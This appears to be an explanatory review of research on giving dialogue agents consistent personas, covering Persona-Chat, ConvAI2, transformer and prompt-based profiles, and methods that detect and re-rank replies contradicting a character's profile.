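The gate $a_t$, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on $h_t$, sets how much the conversation and the persona each influence the next word. An alternative in which the persona affected only the decoder's attention over the words of the incoming message did worse on almost every measure.

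Because the value no longer has to appear in the reply, Zheng and colleagues couldn't test the model by looking for it. Instead, they trained classifiers to guess a trait from 20 combined utterances, since a single one often reveals nothing. Even on real text, the classifiers were right only 90.6 percent of the time for gender, 78.3 percent for four age groups and 62.0 percent for ten dialect regions. When the best model replied to randomly chosen posts, they recovered its assigned gender 77.1 percent of the time, its age group 38.9 percent and its region 22.2 percent. Without traits, accuracy was at chance (50, 25 and 10 percent).

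The traits clearly affect the replies, but this is weaker evidence than a correct answer to "How old are you?". A model can make twenty replies sound slightly more like a woman in her twenties and still give the wrong age in one of them. The developer can still read and edit the profile, but a particular reply is no longer guaranteed to agree with it. Human judges noticed little difference, rating the use of traits at 3.97 out of 5 for the best model and 3.89 for one that had no traits.

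### When few utterances reveal anything

Most real conversation is not about the speakers' traits. A simple word-matching script run on 5.44 million dialogues from PersonalDialog found only 0.88 million, about one in six, that related to them. A model trained on the whole sample may learn to ignore the profile, since it rarely helps to predict the reply, while one trained only on the trait-related dialogues learns to mention traits constantly. For example, when a friend said she was free at the weekend, one such model replied, "Are you in Nanjing or Nanjing?"

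Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Pre-training Based Personalized Dialogue Generation Model with Persona-sparse Data*, deal with this by giving the profile an adjustable weight. Their model is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. At each layer its decoder draws on the profile ($O_T$), the conversation ($O_C$) and the words it has already produced ($O_{\text{prev}}$), and combines them:

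$$O = \alpha O_T + (1-\alpha)\,O_C + O_C + O_{\text{prev}}$$

The second $O_C$ lets the conversation influence the reply even when $\alpha$ is 1. During training, a small classifier, trained on labels from the word-matching script, reads the conversation and sets $\alpha$ high when the reply is likely to involve a trait. It does much the same job as Qian's profile detector, but its output is a continuous weight. After training, a developer can use the predicted weight or set it by hand.

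| Weight on the profile | Replies showing the persona, random dialogues | Replies showing the persona, dialogues that invite it | Fit with the conversation, random dialogues (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($\alpha = 0$) | 12.90% | 51.44% | 1.535 |
| Predicted | 32.80% | 92.13% | 1.487 |
| Full ($\alpha = 1$) | 84.55% | 94.24% | 1.303 |

An automatic classifier that is right only about three times in four produced the first two columns, and human judges produced the third. The predicted weight gives nearly all the benefit when somebody has asked about a trait, and does little harm otherwise. The judges rated the full-weight model's replies to random messages as more consistent with the persona than the replies people had written (1.248 against 1.015, also out of 2). It is doubtful that this is an improvement, because the people had mostly been talking about something other than the persona.

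### Checking a reply against the form

Searching a reply for the right word is not enough to check automatically whether it agrees with a profile. Suppose the profile says that the agent lives in Beijing, and a user announces a trip there. "I am glad you could come to Beijing" agrees with the profile, while "I also hope to visit Beijing one day" names the same city but contradicts the profile. "I'll show you around Tsinghua University" agrees without naming Beijing. These examples come from *Profile Consistency Identification for Open-domain Dialogue Agents* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2020), for which annotators labelled 118,540 Weibo exchanges as agreeing with a profile, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it. The profiles have three keys, which are gender, location and star sign. "She lives in Seattle" counts as irrelevant because it is about somebody else. About two thirds of the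 contradictions occurred naturally, some perhaps because people had moved without updating their profiles. The researchers created the rest by altering a profile.

A classifier trained on these labels was right 91.7 percent of the time. It combines BERT, a pretrained network for reading text, with a second network that follows the structure of keys and values. BERT alone reached 88.0 percent when it read the profile as key-value pairs and 87.1 percent when it read the same facts as sentences, so the format made the check slightly easier. (Researchers also apply this kind of check to identities written as sentences.)

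Song and colleagues then had a search system retrieve 20 candidate replies for each of 100 test messages per key, and used the classifier to reorder them. Contradictions among the top-ranked replies fell from 33 to 11 percent for location and from 20 to 6 percent for star sign, but stayed at 9 percent for gender. For location, the share of replies that agreed with the profile rose only from 10 to 11 percent, while the irrelevant share rose from 57 to 78 percent. The classifier had mostly replaced contradictions with replies that didn't reveal where the agent lived, which is acceptable for many products but doesn't help a user who wants to know.

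### Longer forms

The main objection to attributes is that a fixed list leaves out most of a character, so an agent could be consistent with every entry and still have no recognisable character. Chen and colleagues describe such profiles as sparse, and the four datasets of this kind in their survey have between five and ten keys each. All four include gender and location, and one, built from Chinese live streams, also records the streamer's number of fans.

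Recent systems address this by making the form longer. A large language model can read the whole form in its prompt, so developers don't have to train a detector for each new key. *ANIMASK* (2026) gives each character in a simulated story a card with labelled sections, and repeats the card word for word in every prompt. Besides relationships and core values, the card has entries for speech style, facts the character does not know and skills it lacks. Some entries are conditional and state what the character does if a certain event occurs. A developer could list driving under missing skills on a five-year-old's card, which would supply a limitation that Qian's system couldn't infer.

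Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, tested whether describing a character as a list of attributes loses anything compared with prose. They described 211 characters in a form with 28 fields, had a language model rewrite each form as continuous prose with the same content, and ran both versions on five models. In interviews, where scores averaged about 4.5, the two formats differed by no more than 0.07. In longer scenes with several characters, two of the five models showed a significant difference, but one did better with the form and the other with prose. Each profile had nearly 600 words and about 150 facts, and Jun and colleagues caution that format might still matter for thinner ones. Their result suggests that the early profiles were poor because they held only six facts, and that writing those facts as sentences would not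 have made them richer.

How a form is organised can still matter. *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared a narrative summary of each character with a simple profile card and with a more elaborate schema that links parts of the character to the situations that bring them out. On seven small models, the plain card did no better than the summary overall, and in English it made all seven worse at identifying which side of a character a scene called for. The schema slightly raised the scores of the two small models on which the researchers tested it separately, from 7.85 to 7.97 and from 7.86 to 8.04 out of 10. The schema combined with instructions for using it made almost no difference to two much larger models. These figures come from single runs, but they suggest that a list of traits is a weak guide to behaviour unless it also states when each trait applies,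 and that the strongest models can infer much of this from a summary.

Separate fields also let software look up the facts relevant to a decision. In *ID-RAG*, Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues (2025) store an agent's identity apart from its other memories, as a network of facts such as (Alice, is_politically, Conservative). Before Alice acts, a language model selects the relevant kinds of fact, and the software fetches them and turns each into a plain sentence, such as "Alice is politically Conservative." In a simulated mayoral election, agents built this way recalled their identities better by the fourth of seven time steps than agents that kept everything in one memory, with all three models tested. However, the researchers wrote the facts by hand and left checking actions against them for future work.

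With stored facts, researchers can also write an answer key. *Staying In Character* (2026) includes 4,386 multiple-choice questions on which a character must answer what it could know and refuse what it could not. It keeps the character's manner of expression separate from these facts and lets that manner vary with the situation, because a fixed profile makes a character sound the same in every scene.

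Attributes make replies easier to check, but mainly for facts. A reply either agrees with age = 3 or it doesn't, whereas two careful readers could disagree over whether it fits an entry for core values. A form works very well for the few facts that users ask about and a company has to get right. As the form gets longer, more of its entries need interpreting. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), each persona is a structured record in which every field holds a string of text. A field can therefore contain a whole sentence, which the model has to interpret like any other.

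## Writing an identity as a short text

Some attribute fields can hold a whole sentence. Zhang and colleagues dropped the fields and wrote the persona as sentences alone. They wanted a persona that a developer could read and change, which is hardly possible with the Speaker Model's vectors, and that would then stay the same throughout a conversation. For example, a developer who no longer wants an agent to be a vegetarian can delete one sentence.

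They also wanted an agent that gets to know its partner. A text profile suits that aim because the same format can hold what the partner reveals. If the partner mentions having four children, for example, a system could add that to a second profile. Ordinary users could write profiles too. Mazaré, Humeau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Training Millions of Personalized Dialogue Agents* that most people could easily edit such a short text, whereas a structured database may not contain the relevant facts for everyone.

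No good public collection of conversations came with profiles of this kind, so Zhang and colleagues paid people to produce one.

### How Persona-Chat was made

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, first invented 1,155 characters. They described each character in at least five sentences of no more than 15 words each. The workers saw one example (the vegetarian whose father used to work for Ford) and were told not to describe themselves.

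A second group of workers then rewrote every character's profile. Zhang and colleagues expected people to repeat words from their profiles without noticing, which could let a model find the right reply by matching words without learning anything about meaning. Each rewritten sentence had to describe "a related characteristic that the same person may have", and a warning appeared if the writer reused a content word. "My father worked for Ford" could become "My dad worked in the car industry", but not "My dad was employed by Ford". Some rewrites were further from the original meaning, such as "I love to pamper myself on a regular basis" for "I just got my nails done".

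In the third stage, the researchers paired strangers, gave each person a random character in its original wording, and had them chat for six to eight turns apiece. In an early trial, participants talked too much about their own characters, so the researchers told them to both ask and answer questions. Software rejected messages that copied the profile. This produced 10,907 conversations with 162,064 messages.

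In the published sample, one worker plays a skier who has been to Mexico four times this year, hates Mexican food and has a wife who no longer likes them. The other plays an artist with four children. The artist is about to watch *Game of Thrones* with the children and, on hearing that the skier has none, jokes that the skier gets all the popcorn. The skier adds that there are also Cheetos, which are in the skier's profile. Within twelve short messages, the artist also mentions the children, the show and painting, three of the five facts in the artist's profile.

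### Attention over the sentences

Most sentences in a profile are irrelevant to any given message, so a model needs a way to pick out the relevant ones. The simpler systems that Zhang and colleagues tried add the profile's words to those of the conversation and don't distinguish between the two. Their *profile memory network* keeps the profile separate and uses attention, a method for weighting pieces of input by their relevance.

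The network adds up the embeddings of the words in the conversation to get one list of numbers, $q$, and does the same for each profile sentence to get $p_i$. It then measures how similar $q$ is to each $p_i$, turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1, and adds the weighted sentences to $q$:

$$s_i = \frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,\,p_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\text{sim}(q,\,p_j)}}, \qquad q^+ = q + \sum_i s_i\, p_i$$

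Suppose the message is "What did you have for dinner?" and the profile has three sentences. The similarity scores here are invented.

| Profile sentence | Similarity to the message | $e^{\text{similarity}}$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am a vegetarian. | 0.8 | 2.23 | 0.53 |
| I like swimming. | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.26 |
| My father used to work for Ford. | −0.1 | 0.90 | 0.21 |

The weights are the entries in the third column divided by their total, 4.24. The new list is $q^+ = q + 0.53\,p_1 + 0.26\,p_2 + 0.21\,p_3$. The network compares $q^+$ with every candidate reply and picks the most similar. The score for "I made a lentil curry" should now rise relative to the score for "I had a steak", because more than half of what the profile added to $q$ came from the sentence about being a vegetarian.

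The sentences about swimming and the Ford still have nearly half the weight between them. When the network ranks replies, the similarity is a cosine, which stays between −1 and 1, so this formula always gives every sentence some weight. Training can only move the embeddings so that relevant sentences score higher than the rest.

### How much of the gain was shared words

Zhang and colleagues measured how often four systems chose the true reply from 20 candidates (hits@1) when given no profile, the speaker's original profile or the rewritten profile.

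| System | No profile | Original profile | Rewritten profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching, with nothing learned | 21.4% | 41.0% | 20.7% |
| Learned embeddings, profile mixed with the conversation | 31.8% | 49.1% | 32.2% |
| Attention over the profile | 31.8% | 50.9% | 35.4% |
| Attention over the profile, then over past conversations | 34.9% | 51.1% | 35.1% |

The original profiles raise the attention network's score by 19.1 points and the rewritten ones by 3.6, so about four fifths of the gain disappears when the shared words are removed. The system in the top row only counts matching words, giving rare ones more weight, yet it gains 19.6 points from the original profiles, which suggests that word matching explains much of the attention network's gain too. When a profile mentions Cheetos, the candidate containing "Cheetos" is usually the right answer, so a system can find it without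 understanding the profile. The software that stopped workers from copying their profiles evidently still let them reuse many single words.

This comparison is a little harsh on the learned systems, because a rewritten sentence can also carry less information. Even a human reader might not connect a love of pampering with a remark about nails. But the training results also suggest that the network learns to do little beyond matching words when that is enough to get by. Both of its scores in the table come from training on the rewritten profiles. After training on the originals, it scored 47.3 percent with original profiles but 30.2 percent with rewritten ones, which is worse than with no profile.

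(The partner's profile didn't help. The attention network scored 29.9 percent with it, and Zhang and colleagues think this is because most of the players kept to their own interests.)

For models that write a reply word by word, the simplest way to add a profile is to put it in front of the conversation. This made the model slightly worse, raising its perplexity from 38.08 to 40.53. An LSTM encoder reads the profile and then the conversation, and passes only its final state to the decoder. That single vector has to hold both the five profile sentences and everything said so far.

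A second generator stored each profile sentence separately and let the decoder attend to the sentences again at every word. Its perplexity fell to 34.54 with the original profiles but was 38.21 with rewritten ones. That was no better than using no profile, so here too the benefit depended on shared words.

### Profiles from real comments

A thousand or so invented characters are few for training a neural network. Mazaré and colleagues built profiles automatically from 1.7 billion Reddit comments. For each user, their program kept sentences of 4 to 20 words that contained "I" or "my", a verb, and at least one noun, pronoun or adjective. This produced more than 5 million profiles, attached to over 700 million exchanges. The rules are crude and treat a passing mood, such as "I am feeling happy today", as a lasting trait.

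Their best network chose the true reply from 100 candidates 69.1 percent of the time without a profile and 74.4 percent of the time with a profile of up to 100 sentences. When they replaced the selected sentences with random ones by the same user, the network still scored 73.8 percent. It scored 66.9 percent with random sentences from any user. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from having text by the right person, rather than from choosing sentences in which that person describes themselves. A stricter filter, which favoured sentences resembling the Persona-Chat profiles, lowered the score to 72.5 percent.

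A hundred random remarks are closer to the data from which the Speaker Model learned its vectors than to a description. They probably help for some of the same reasons, such as revealing a user's favourite topics. Unlike the Speaker Model, the network needs no further training for a new user, because it takes that user's remarks as input.

The Reddit network transferred badly without further training. On Persona-Chat with rewritten profiles, it chose the true reply from 20 candidates only 25.6 percent of the time, against 42.1 percent for a network trained on Persona-Chat alone. Training on Reddit first and then on Persona-Chat gave 60.7 percent. Mazaré and colleagues suspect that the two kinds of profile differ in style. The invented characters do seem unlike what people write about themselves, but a network already trained on a lot of real conversation learns to use them much faster.

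Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dialogue Language Model with Large-Scale Persona Data Engineering*, replaced the crude rules with a trained model. The model summarises any personal fact in a comment as a triple, such as (I, like, swimming), and returns nothing if the comment has none. They ran it over 5.6 billion Reddit comments and, after filtering, had 36 million personas to train a generator on.

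Extraction on this scale introduces a bias because each profile came from the replies that the generator had to predict. In training, a fact in the profile was therefore almost always relevant to the reply, and a model can learn to talk about its profile whenever it has one. Training only on trait-related dialogues had a similar effect on Zheng's Weibo model, which kept mentioning Nanjing. Hong and colleagues added facts about unrelated people to each profile, leaving out any of the same type as a real one so that the profile wouldn't contradict itself. The generator then has to use the conversation to determine which facts are relevant.

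An automatic classifier counted the replies to Persona-Chat messages that followed from the profile. The share was 11.6 percent after pretraining without profiles, 33.8 percent with profiles and 42.7 percent with the unrelated facts mixed in. Further training on Persona-Chat narrowed the differences (19.2, 37.0 and 39.1 percent) but didn't remove them. These figures measure how often replies use the profile. The share of replies that contradicted it changed much less.

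### A contest and a pretrained model

Persona-Chat became the field's standard test largely through ConvAI2, a contest held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2018. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) reports that 23 teams entered. To keep the test fair, the organisers collected another 1,015 secret conversations between 100 new characters. Hugging Face came first on all three automatic scores. Its perplexity was 16.28, against 29.8 for the organisers' own generator, and it chose the true reply 80.7 percent of the time, against 55.2 percent for their best ranking system. The grand prize went to Lost in Conversation, whose system people most enjoyed talking to.

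The third score, F1, measures how many words a generated reply shares with the human one, and it proved a poor guide to reply quality. The organisers found that a system could answer every message with "i am you to do and your is like" and score 19.6, just above Hugging Face's 19.5.

*TransferTransfo* (Wolf, Sanh and colleagues, 2019) describes Hugging Face's entry, which puts the profile before the conversation. This arrangement had made the earlier generator worse, but the new model is a transformer, in which every new word can attend directly to every earlier word. When the model answers a question about hobbies, it can use the profile line "I am an artist" however many messages have come in between, without an encoder first compressing the line into a summary. It therefore doesn't need a separate memory for the profile.

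Putting the profile and the conversation into one sequence makes it harder to tell whose words are whose. "I have four children" might come from the profile, the agent or its partner. Wolf and colleagues therefore sum three embeddings for each word, which represent the word itself, its position and its source (the profile, the agent or the partner). All profile sentences share the same set of positions, so their order makes no difference.

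The transformer had already learned to predict the next word in more than 7,000 unpublished books. Fine-tuning on Persona-Chat then trained it to predict the words of the real reply and to tell that reply apart from a few random ones, which took about ten hours on four graphics processors. Wolf and colleagues changed the network and the training together, so it's unclear from the score how much each contributed. They suspect that perplexity was low partly because conversations in Persona-Chat open with the same greetings and borrow phrases from the profiles.

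*Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025) traces most datasets for personalised dialogue back to Persona-Chat and ConvAI2.

### From profile to instruction

In TransferTransfo, the profile is text at the start of the input, but the model still had to be trained on thousands of conversations to learn to use it. In *Few-Shot Bot*, Madotto, Lin and colleagues (2021) avoided that training by giving GPT-J, a general language model with 6 billion parameters, a prompt with six sample conversations from Persona-Chat, followed by a new profile and the conversation so far. The model continues the prompt by ordinary next-word prediction. Because each sample shows a speaker who talks in line with a profile, the most probable continuation is a reply in line with the new one. A developer can therefore change the character by changing the profile text, without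 changing any of the model's parameters.

This system had a perplexity of 12.6, while four chatbots trained on full sets of conversations had perplexities between 8.4 and 11.2. Its F1 was 18.7, within a few points of theirs, though the contest had shown that F1 is a poor guide to quality. Madotto and colleagues also found that larger models did better on every task they tried, which suggested that the remaining gap might close as models grew.

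Once companies had trained language models to follow written instructions, the sample conversations became optional too. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test for AI systems that operate a computer on somebody's behalf, uses a language model to play the user. Its prompt begins with "You are role-playing a person with the following profile. Stay fully in character" and then asks the model to let the traits shape its choices and language. The preamble ends with "Do not announce that you are role-playing", and the profile follows. For comparison, the researchers also run a version with no profile, whose preamble is "You are a person."

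A modern persona text contains a description of somebody and directions for using it. Persona-Chat profiles contained only the description, and a model had to learn how to use it from 10,907 dialogues in which people played their assigned profiles.

The description has also grown. According to *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026), a role profile typically covers name, age, occupation, typical emotional reactions, skills, catchphrases, family background, formative events and relationships with the other people in the scene. Even a bystander can have a full character. Robert Chen, one of 80 bystanders in *Implicit Behavioral Alignment of Language Agents in High-Stakes Crowd Simulations* (2025), is a 45-year-old maths teacher and former engineer with a dry sense of humour, who speaks precisely and makes the occasional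 maths pun. His profile also limits his knowledge to mathematics, statistics and logical puzzles.

Most people who create chatbots on Character.AI write far less than the site allows. Lee and Joseph (2025), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, collected about 3 million chatbots from the site, which had over 20 million monthly users in October 2024. A creator can write a long description of up to 500 characters and a definition of up to 32,000 characters, or several thousand words. Only 33 percent of the chatbots had a long description, and only 4 percent had a definition.

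The site's quick form requires a greeting, which is the character's opening message. A greeting shows the model how the character talks instead of describing it, and may affect the model's replies more than its length suggests. At least a quarter of the characters also come from known films, games or other fictional worlds, which probably already appear often in the language model's training data.

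However, a written instruction doesn't fully control the model. Jun and colleagues compared how well models played moral and immoral characters, using the same long profiles as in their comparison of forms and prose. All five models scored 5.9 to 9.2 points lower in scenes with mostly immoral characters than in scenes with mostly moral ones, where their averages ran from about 25 to 45. Rewriting a good character's profile to make the character bad, while keeping the basic details, lowered two models' scores by about 20 points. Making a bad character good raised them by less than 4.

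The models could still play an immoral extravert as an extravert, but had trouble mainly with goals and moral values. In one family of models, the gap grew from 4.5 to 7.6 points during training towards replies people prefer. Part of the profile therefore conflicts with the character the developer has already trained into the model, and this conflict is greater for a villain's profile than for a teacher's.

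### What the sentences leave out

The ConvAI2 organisers called their own test a "meet-and-greet task" with shallow topics, and remarked that a model could imitate the chat about *Game of Thrones* without any knowledge of the show. The characters are also shallow because the sentences in their profiles are mostly unconnected. For example, nothing in the skier's profile links the unhappy marriage to the four trips to Mexico.

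A short profile seems to be more of a problem than an invented character. Jun and colleagues also compared 109 characters from well-known films, dramas and animations with 102 new ones, all with long profiles. In interviews, famous and invented characters both averaged around 4.5, and their scores differed by at most 0.07. In longer scenes the invented characters did slightly better, though the difference was significant for only one model. A model can evidently play a character it has never read about if the profile is long enough. Their caution about thinner profiles applies here too, since most Character.AI users write thin ones.

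A longer text can still omit traits that matter. *Is He Extroverted?* (2026) takes scenes from *Friends*, *Frasier* and *The Office* in which a character has to make a choice, and annotators mark the traits that probably influence the choice but are missing from a basic description of the character. These traits vary by scene, so the author of a profile would have to foresee the questions to include them. Qian's system had the same difficulty when somebody asked its five-year-old persona whether he was married. A language model can often make a sensible guess, which Qian's system could not, but it is then making up part of the character.

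There is better evidence for the objection that these characters are unlike real people. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used simple word matching to tell a speaker's true profile from decoys, with 94.3 percent accuracy after a chat of a few minutes. Researchers had paid the speakers to bring up their hobbies, and an agent trained on Persona-Chat learns from these conversations. People reveal much less in real conversation, as Zheng's group found on Weibo, and *A Stack-Propagation Framework for Low-Resource Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2024) notes that people on social media are very careful when someone asks about them.

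One remedy is to base the text on a real person. *MOSAIC* (2025) turns people's survey answers into first-person descriptions. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) has a language model condense a respondent's earlier answers into a profile of up to 1,500 words, with headed sections on topics such as worldview, reasoning style and tolerance for uncertainty. *S²-MAS* (2026) cites work by Park and colleagues, who went further and built agents from interviews and surveys with 1,052 Americans. They judged each agent's answers against how consistently the same person answered when asked twice, which is a sensible standard because people sometimes change their answers.

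Such data is expensive, and researchers who need a whole population usually have to invent most of it. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) explains that large public datasets such as the US census mainly record how common each trait is, not how traits combine in one person. Software that draws each trait separately can match how common every trait is in the population and still produce combinations that no real person has. This is a serious problem for a simulated opinion poll, but it hardly matters for a single chatbot, whose owner may want a character unlike anyone alive.

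Profile texts are weakest at capturing how a person talks. "I like to ski" is the same sentence whether the skier comes from Manchester or Texas, and the workers wrote all 1,155 characters in much the same plain English. Later systems add a speaking style in various ways. *Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026) reviews several, including RoleLLM, which adds examples of a character's speech, and CoSER, which adds the character's inner thoughts. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) groups real commenters by their measured writing style, such as how much they use people-focused language. It then gives each agent a demographic profile, the averages for one group, a description of that group's style and sample comments by its members. This gives the agent a recognisable style, but it is the style of a group rather than of one person.

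Quoting the person directly doesn't solve the problem either. Merrill and Srivastava's prompts for the simulated meetings included examples of each speaker's statements, but without fine-tuning the speakers were still hard to tell apart.

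## Is a description enough, or must replies be checked for contradictions?

A profile text is useful only if the agent's replies agree with it, and giving a model the text does not ensure that they will. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*, used a classifier to compare replies on Persona-Chat with the speaker's profile. The classifier found contradictions in 12.9 percent of replies from a model that never received the profile and 12.2 percent from a similar model that received it before each message. The rate was 9.0 percent for the best of the existing systems they tested, a transformer, and 1.2 percent for the people who had played the characters.

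Researchers disagree about how to make agents follow their profiles. If the data are the main cause of incoherence, as Gao and colleagues suspected, better conversations and larger models should eventually solve the problem. Song and colleagues instead blame the training objective. For each word $y_t$ of the real reply, ordinary training reduces $-\log p(y_t)$, which is small when the model gives that word a high probability. If a vegetarian character's real reply is "I made a lentil curry", training makes "lentil" more probable and every other word in that position less probable. It treats "steak" and "mushroom" the same way, although only "steak" contradicts the profile.

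This argument is not decisive, because people who play a character almost never contradict it. A model that had learned to reply exactly as they do would almost never contradict it either, even without a special penalty for contradictions. The dispute is therefore about how close real models come to that ideal, and whether they need a separate check to catch the contradictions that remain.

### Contradiction as a classification problem

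Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, call an utterance a contradiction if it conflicts with something the same agent said earlier, and a persona contradiction if it conflicts with the agent's profile. Neither term requires a strict logical contradiction. "I'm a lawyer" and "I'm a doctor" could both be true, but Welleck and colleagues count them as a contradiction because the same person is unlikely to say both. They also count looking forward to a basketball game as a contradiction of "I don't like attending sporting events". This looser definition matches what users find jarring, but people can disagree about what it covers, since somebody who dislikes sporting events might still look forward to a game in which their daughter is playing.

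Researchers used natural language inference (NLI) to detect contradictions automatically. An NLI classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Existing training data didn't suit conversation. A classifier trained on sentences about photographs correctly labelled only 47 percent of sentence pairs from Persona-Chat, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 35 percent.

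Welleck and colleagues built a new dataset without labelling every pair by hand. Workers recorded the main fact in each of 10,832 profile sentences as a triple, such as (I, have pet, dog). A program then attached the triple to utterances by people with that sentence in their profile, provided that the utterance mentioned the dog or closely resembled the sentence. Simple rules turned the triples into labels. These examples are slightly shortened:

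| Rule | First sentence | Second sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same triple | Music helps me focus for my chess tournaments | I like to play chess | Entailment |
| Independent facts | My vehicle is an older car | I have pets | Neutral |
| Opposite relation | I do not enjoy preparing food | I like to cook | Contradiction |
| Different value | Height is missing from my stature | I am 7 foot tall | Contradiction |
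| Different number | I have a brother and 3 sisters | I have a brother and four sisters | Contradiction |

The Dialogue NLI dataset has 310,110 training pairs of sentences, about a third of them contradictions. The best classifier, which compares the two sentences word by word, correctly classified 88.2 percent of the test pairs.

Some of the labels are doubtful. Three people relabelled each of the 16,500 test pairs, and for a quarter of the pairs, at most one agreed with the rule-based label. On the remaining pairs, the classifier's accuracy rose to 92.5 percent. The rules also assume that two different answers to where somebody lives always conflict. Applied literally, this rule would make "I live in London" contradict "I live in England".

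### Moving contradictions down the list

The classifier can improve a system that chooses its reply from a list. Suppose the dialogue model gives candidate $i$ the score $s_i$, with $s_1$ the highest. The classifier compares the candidate with every profile sentence. If it finds no contradiction, the candidate's contradiction score $c_i$ is zero, and otherwise $c_i$ is the classifier's highest confidence in a contradiction. The new score is

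$$s_i^{\text{new}} = s_i - \lambda\,(s_1 - s_k)\,c_i$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $k$ sets how far a contradicting reply can fall. With $\lambda = 1$, a top reply that the classifier is certain is a contradiction drops to the score of the reply in position $k$. The penalty depends on the gap between two of the model's own scores, so it works whether those scores are large or small.

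Suppose somebody asks the vegetarian agent about dinner, with $\lambda = 1$ and $k = 3$.

| Candidate | Old score | Contradiction score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I grilled a steak | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.615 |
| I made a lentil curry | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| I haven't eaten yet | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

The steak reply's score drops by $1 \times (0.90 - 0.60) \times 0.95 = 0.285$ and it falls to second place, so the agent says it made a curry. If every candidate had mentioned meat, re-ranking could not have produced a vegetarian answer.

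Welleck and colleagues tested the method on the strongest ranking model from the Persona-Chat experiments. They built three test sets, about possessions, likes and personal attributes, and used $\lambda = 1$ and $k = 10$.

| Test set | Contradiction ranked first, before | After | Reply agreeing with the profile ranked first, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possessions | 32.5% | 8.96% | 55.2% | 74.6% |
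| Likes | 17.6% | 4.1% | 77.9% | 90.6% |
| Attributes | 8.0% | 5.7% | 87.5% | 88.6% |

The researchers deliberately included many contradictions in the lists, so these rates don't estimate how often an agent contradicts itself in conversation. Each list held the true reply, ten candidates that agreed with the profile, ten that contradicted it and ten chosen at random. Picking at random would have produced a contradiction 32 percent of the time, so on possessions the original model avoided contradictions no better than chance. The test also favours the classifier, which learned from labels made with the same triples that determined which candidates agreed with or contradicted the profile.

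The improvement was smaller when people talked to the system. After 100 conversations with each version, annotators marked 23 percent of the original model's utterances as contradictions and 19 percent of the re-ranked model's. Adjusting for each annotator's strictness widened the gap to 25 versus 16 percent, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the standard deviations were 8 and 6 points.

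### Would a better model need the check?

Kim, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Will I Sound Like Me?*, gave the same kind of list to three of the best generators on Persona-Chat, including TransferTransfo, the contest entry by Wolf and colleagues, and Blender, then the leading open-domain chatbot. When the models ranked the candidates by perplexity, they put a contradiction first in 42 to 47 percent of cases, which is worse than chance, and the true reply first in only 8 to 19 percent.

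The contradicting replies shared more words with the profile than the true replies did, but were further from it in meaning. For example, one character is a blonde girl with short hair. In the true reply, which says that her hair is short and blonde, the word "blonde" had a perplexity of 462. In a contradicting reply that asks about the partner's hair and adds "Mine is brown", "brown" had a perplexity of 17. Across all such pairs, perplexity averaged 107 for the contradicting words and 280 for the correct ones. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because almost any colour is easier to predict right after a question about colour. Still, "brown" should be harder to predict for a model that makes full use of the profile. Kim and colleagues conclude that these models behave more like plain language models than like models conditioned on a persona.

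Their remedy adds no separate classifier. Before choosing each word, the agent works out which persona an imagined listener would infer from it. The listener considers three personas, the agent's own and two others. Let $S(u \mid i)$ be the probability that the ordinary model gives the next word $u$ under persona $i$, and let $p(i)$ be the listener's belief in that persona so far. The listener updates this belief by Bayes' rule, and the agent then favours words that point to its own persona:

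$$L(i \mid u) = \frac{S(u \mid i)^{\beta}\, p(i)}{\sum_{i'} S(u \mid i')^{\beta}\, p(i')}, \qquad S_{\text{new}}(u \mid i) \propto L(i \mid u)^{\alpha}\, S(u \mid i)$$

The exponent $\beta$ sets how much a single word affects the listener, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the agent gives to the listener's belief. In this invented example, both are 1, and the listener starts by assigning equal probability to all three personas.

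| Next word | Probability as the vegetarian | As the second persona | As the third persona | Listener's belief in the vegetarian | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| steak | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.010 |
| curry | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.020 |

The ordinary model slightly prefers "steak" even with the vegetarian profile. But "steak" is even more probable under the other two personas, so a listener who heard it would doubt that the speaker was the vegetarian. After the adjustment, "curry" is about twice as probable. The listener's new belief becomes the starting point for the next word.

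The method depends on useful personas for comparison. If the two alternatives were also vegetarians, "curry" would be no more distinctive than "steak". Kim and colleagues therefore trained a memory to choose the two alternatives for each conversation, which worked better than choosing them at random. As $\alpha$ rises, the agent increasingly copies its profile. One agent with cats and a job in construction produced "construction workers earn 5 cats" when $\alpha$ was 10.

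The next table shows how often each system ranked a contradictory reply first. The first generator, ControlSeq2Seq, is an older type of network that was trained on Twitter data and then on Persona-Chat.

| Generator | Profile alone | Imagined listener | NLI re-ranking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlSeq2Seq | 46.3% | 24.5% | 8.1% | 7.0% |
| TransferTransfo | 46.5% | 19.7% | 9.8% | 5.4% |
| Blender | 42.4% | 19.6% | 6.0% | 5.7% |

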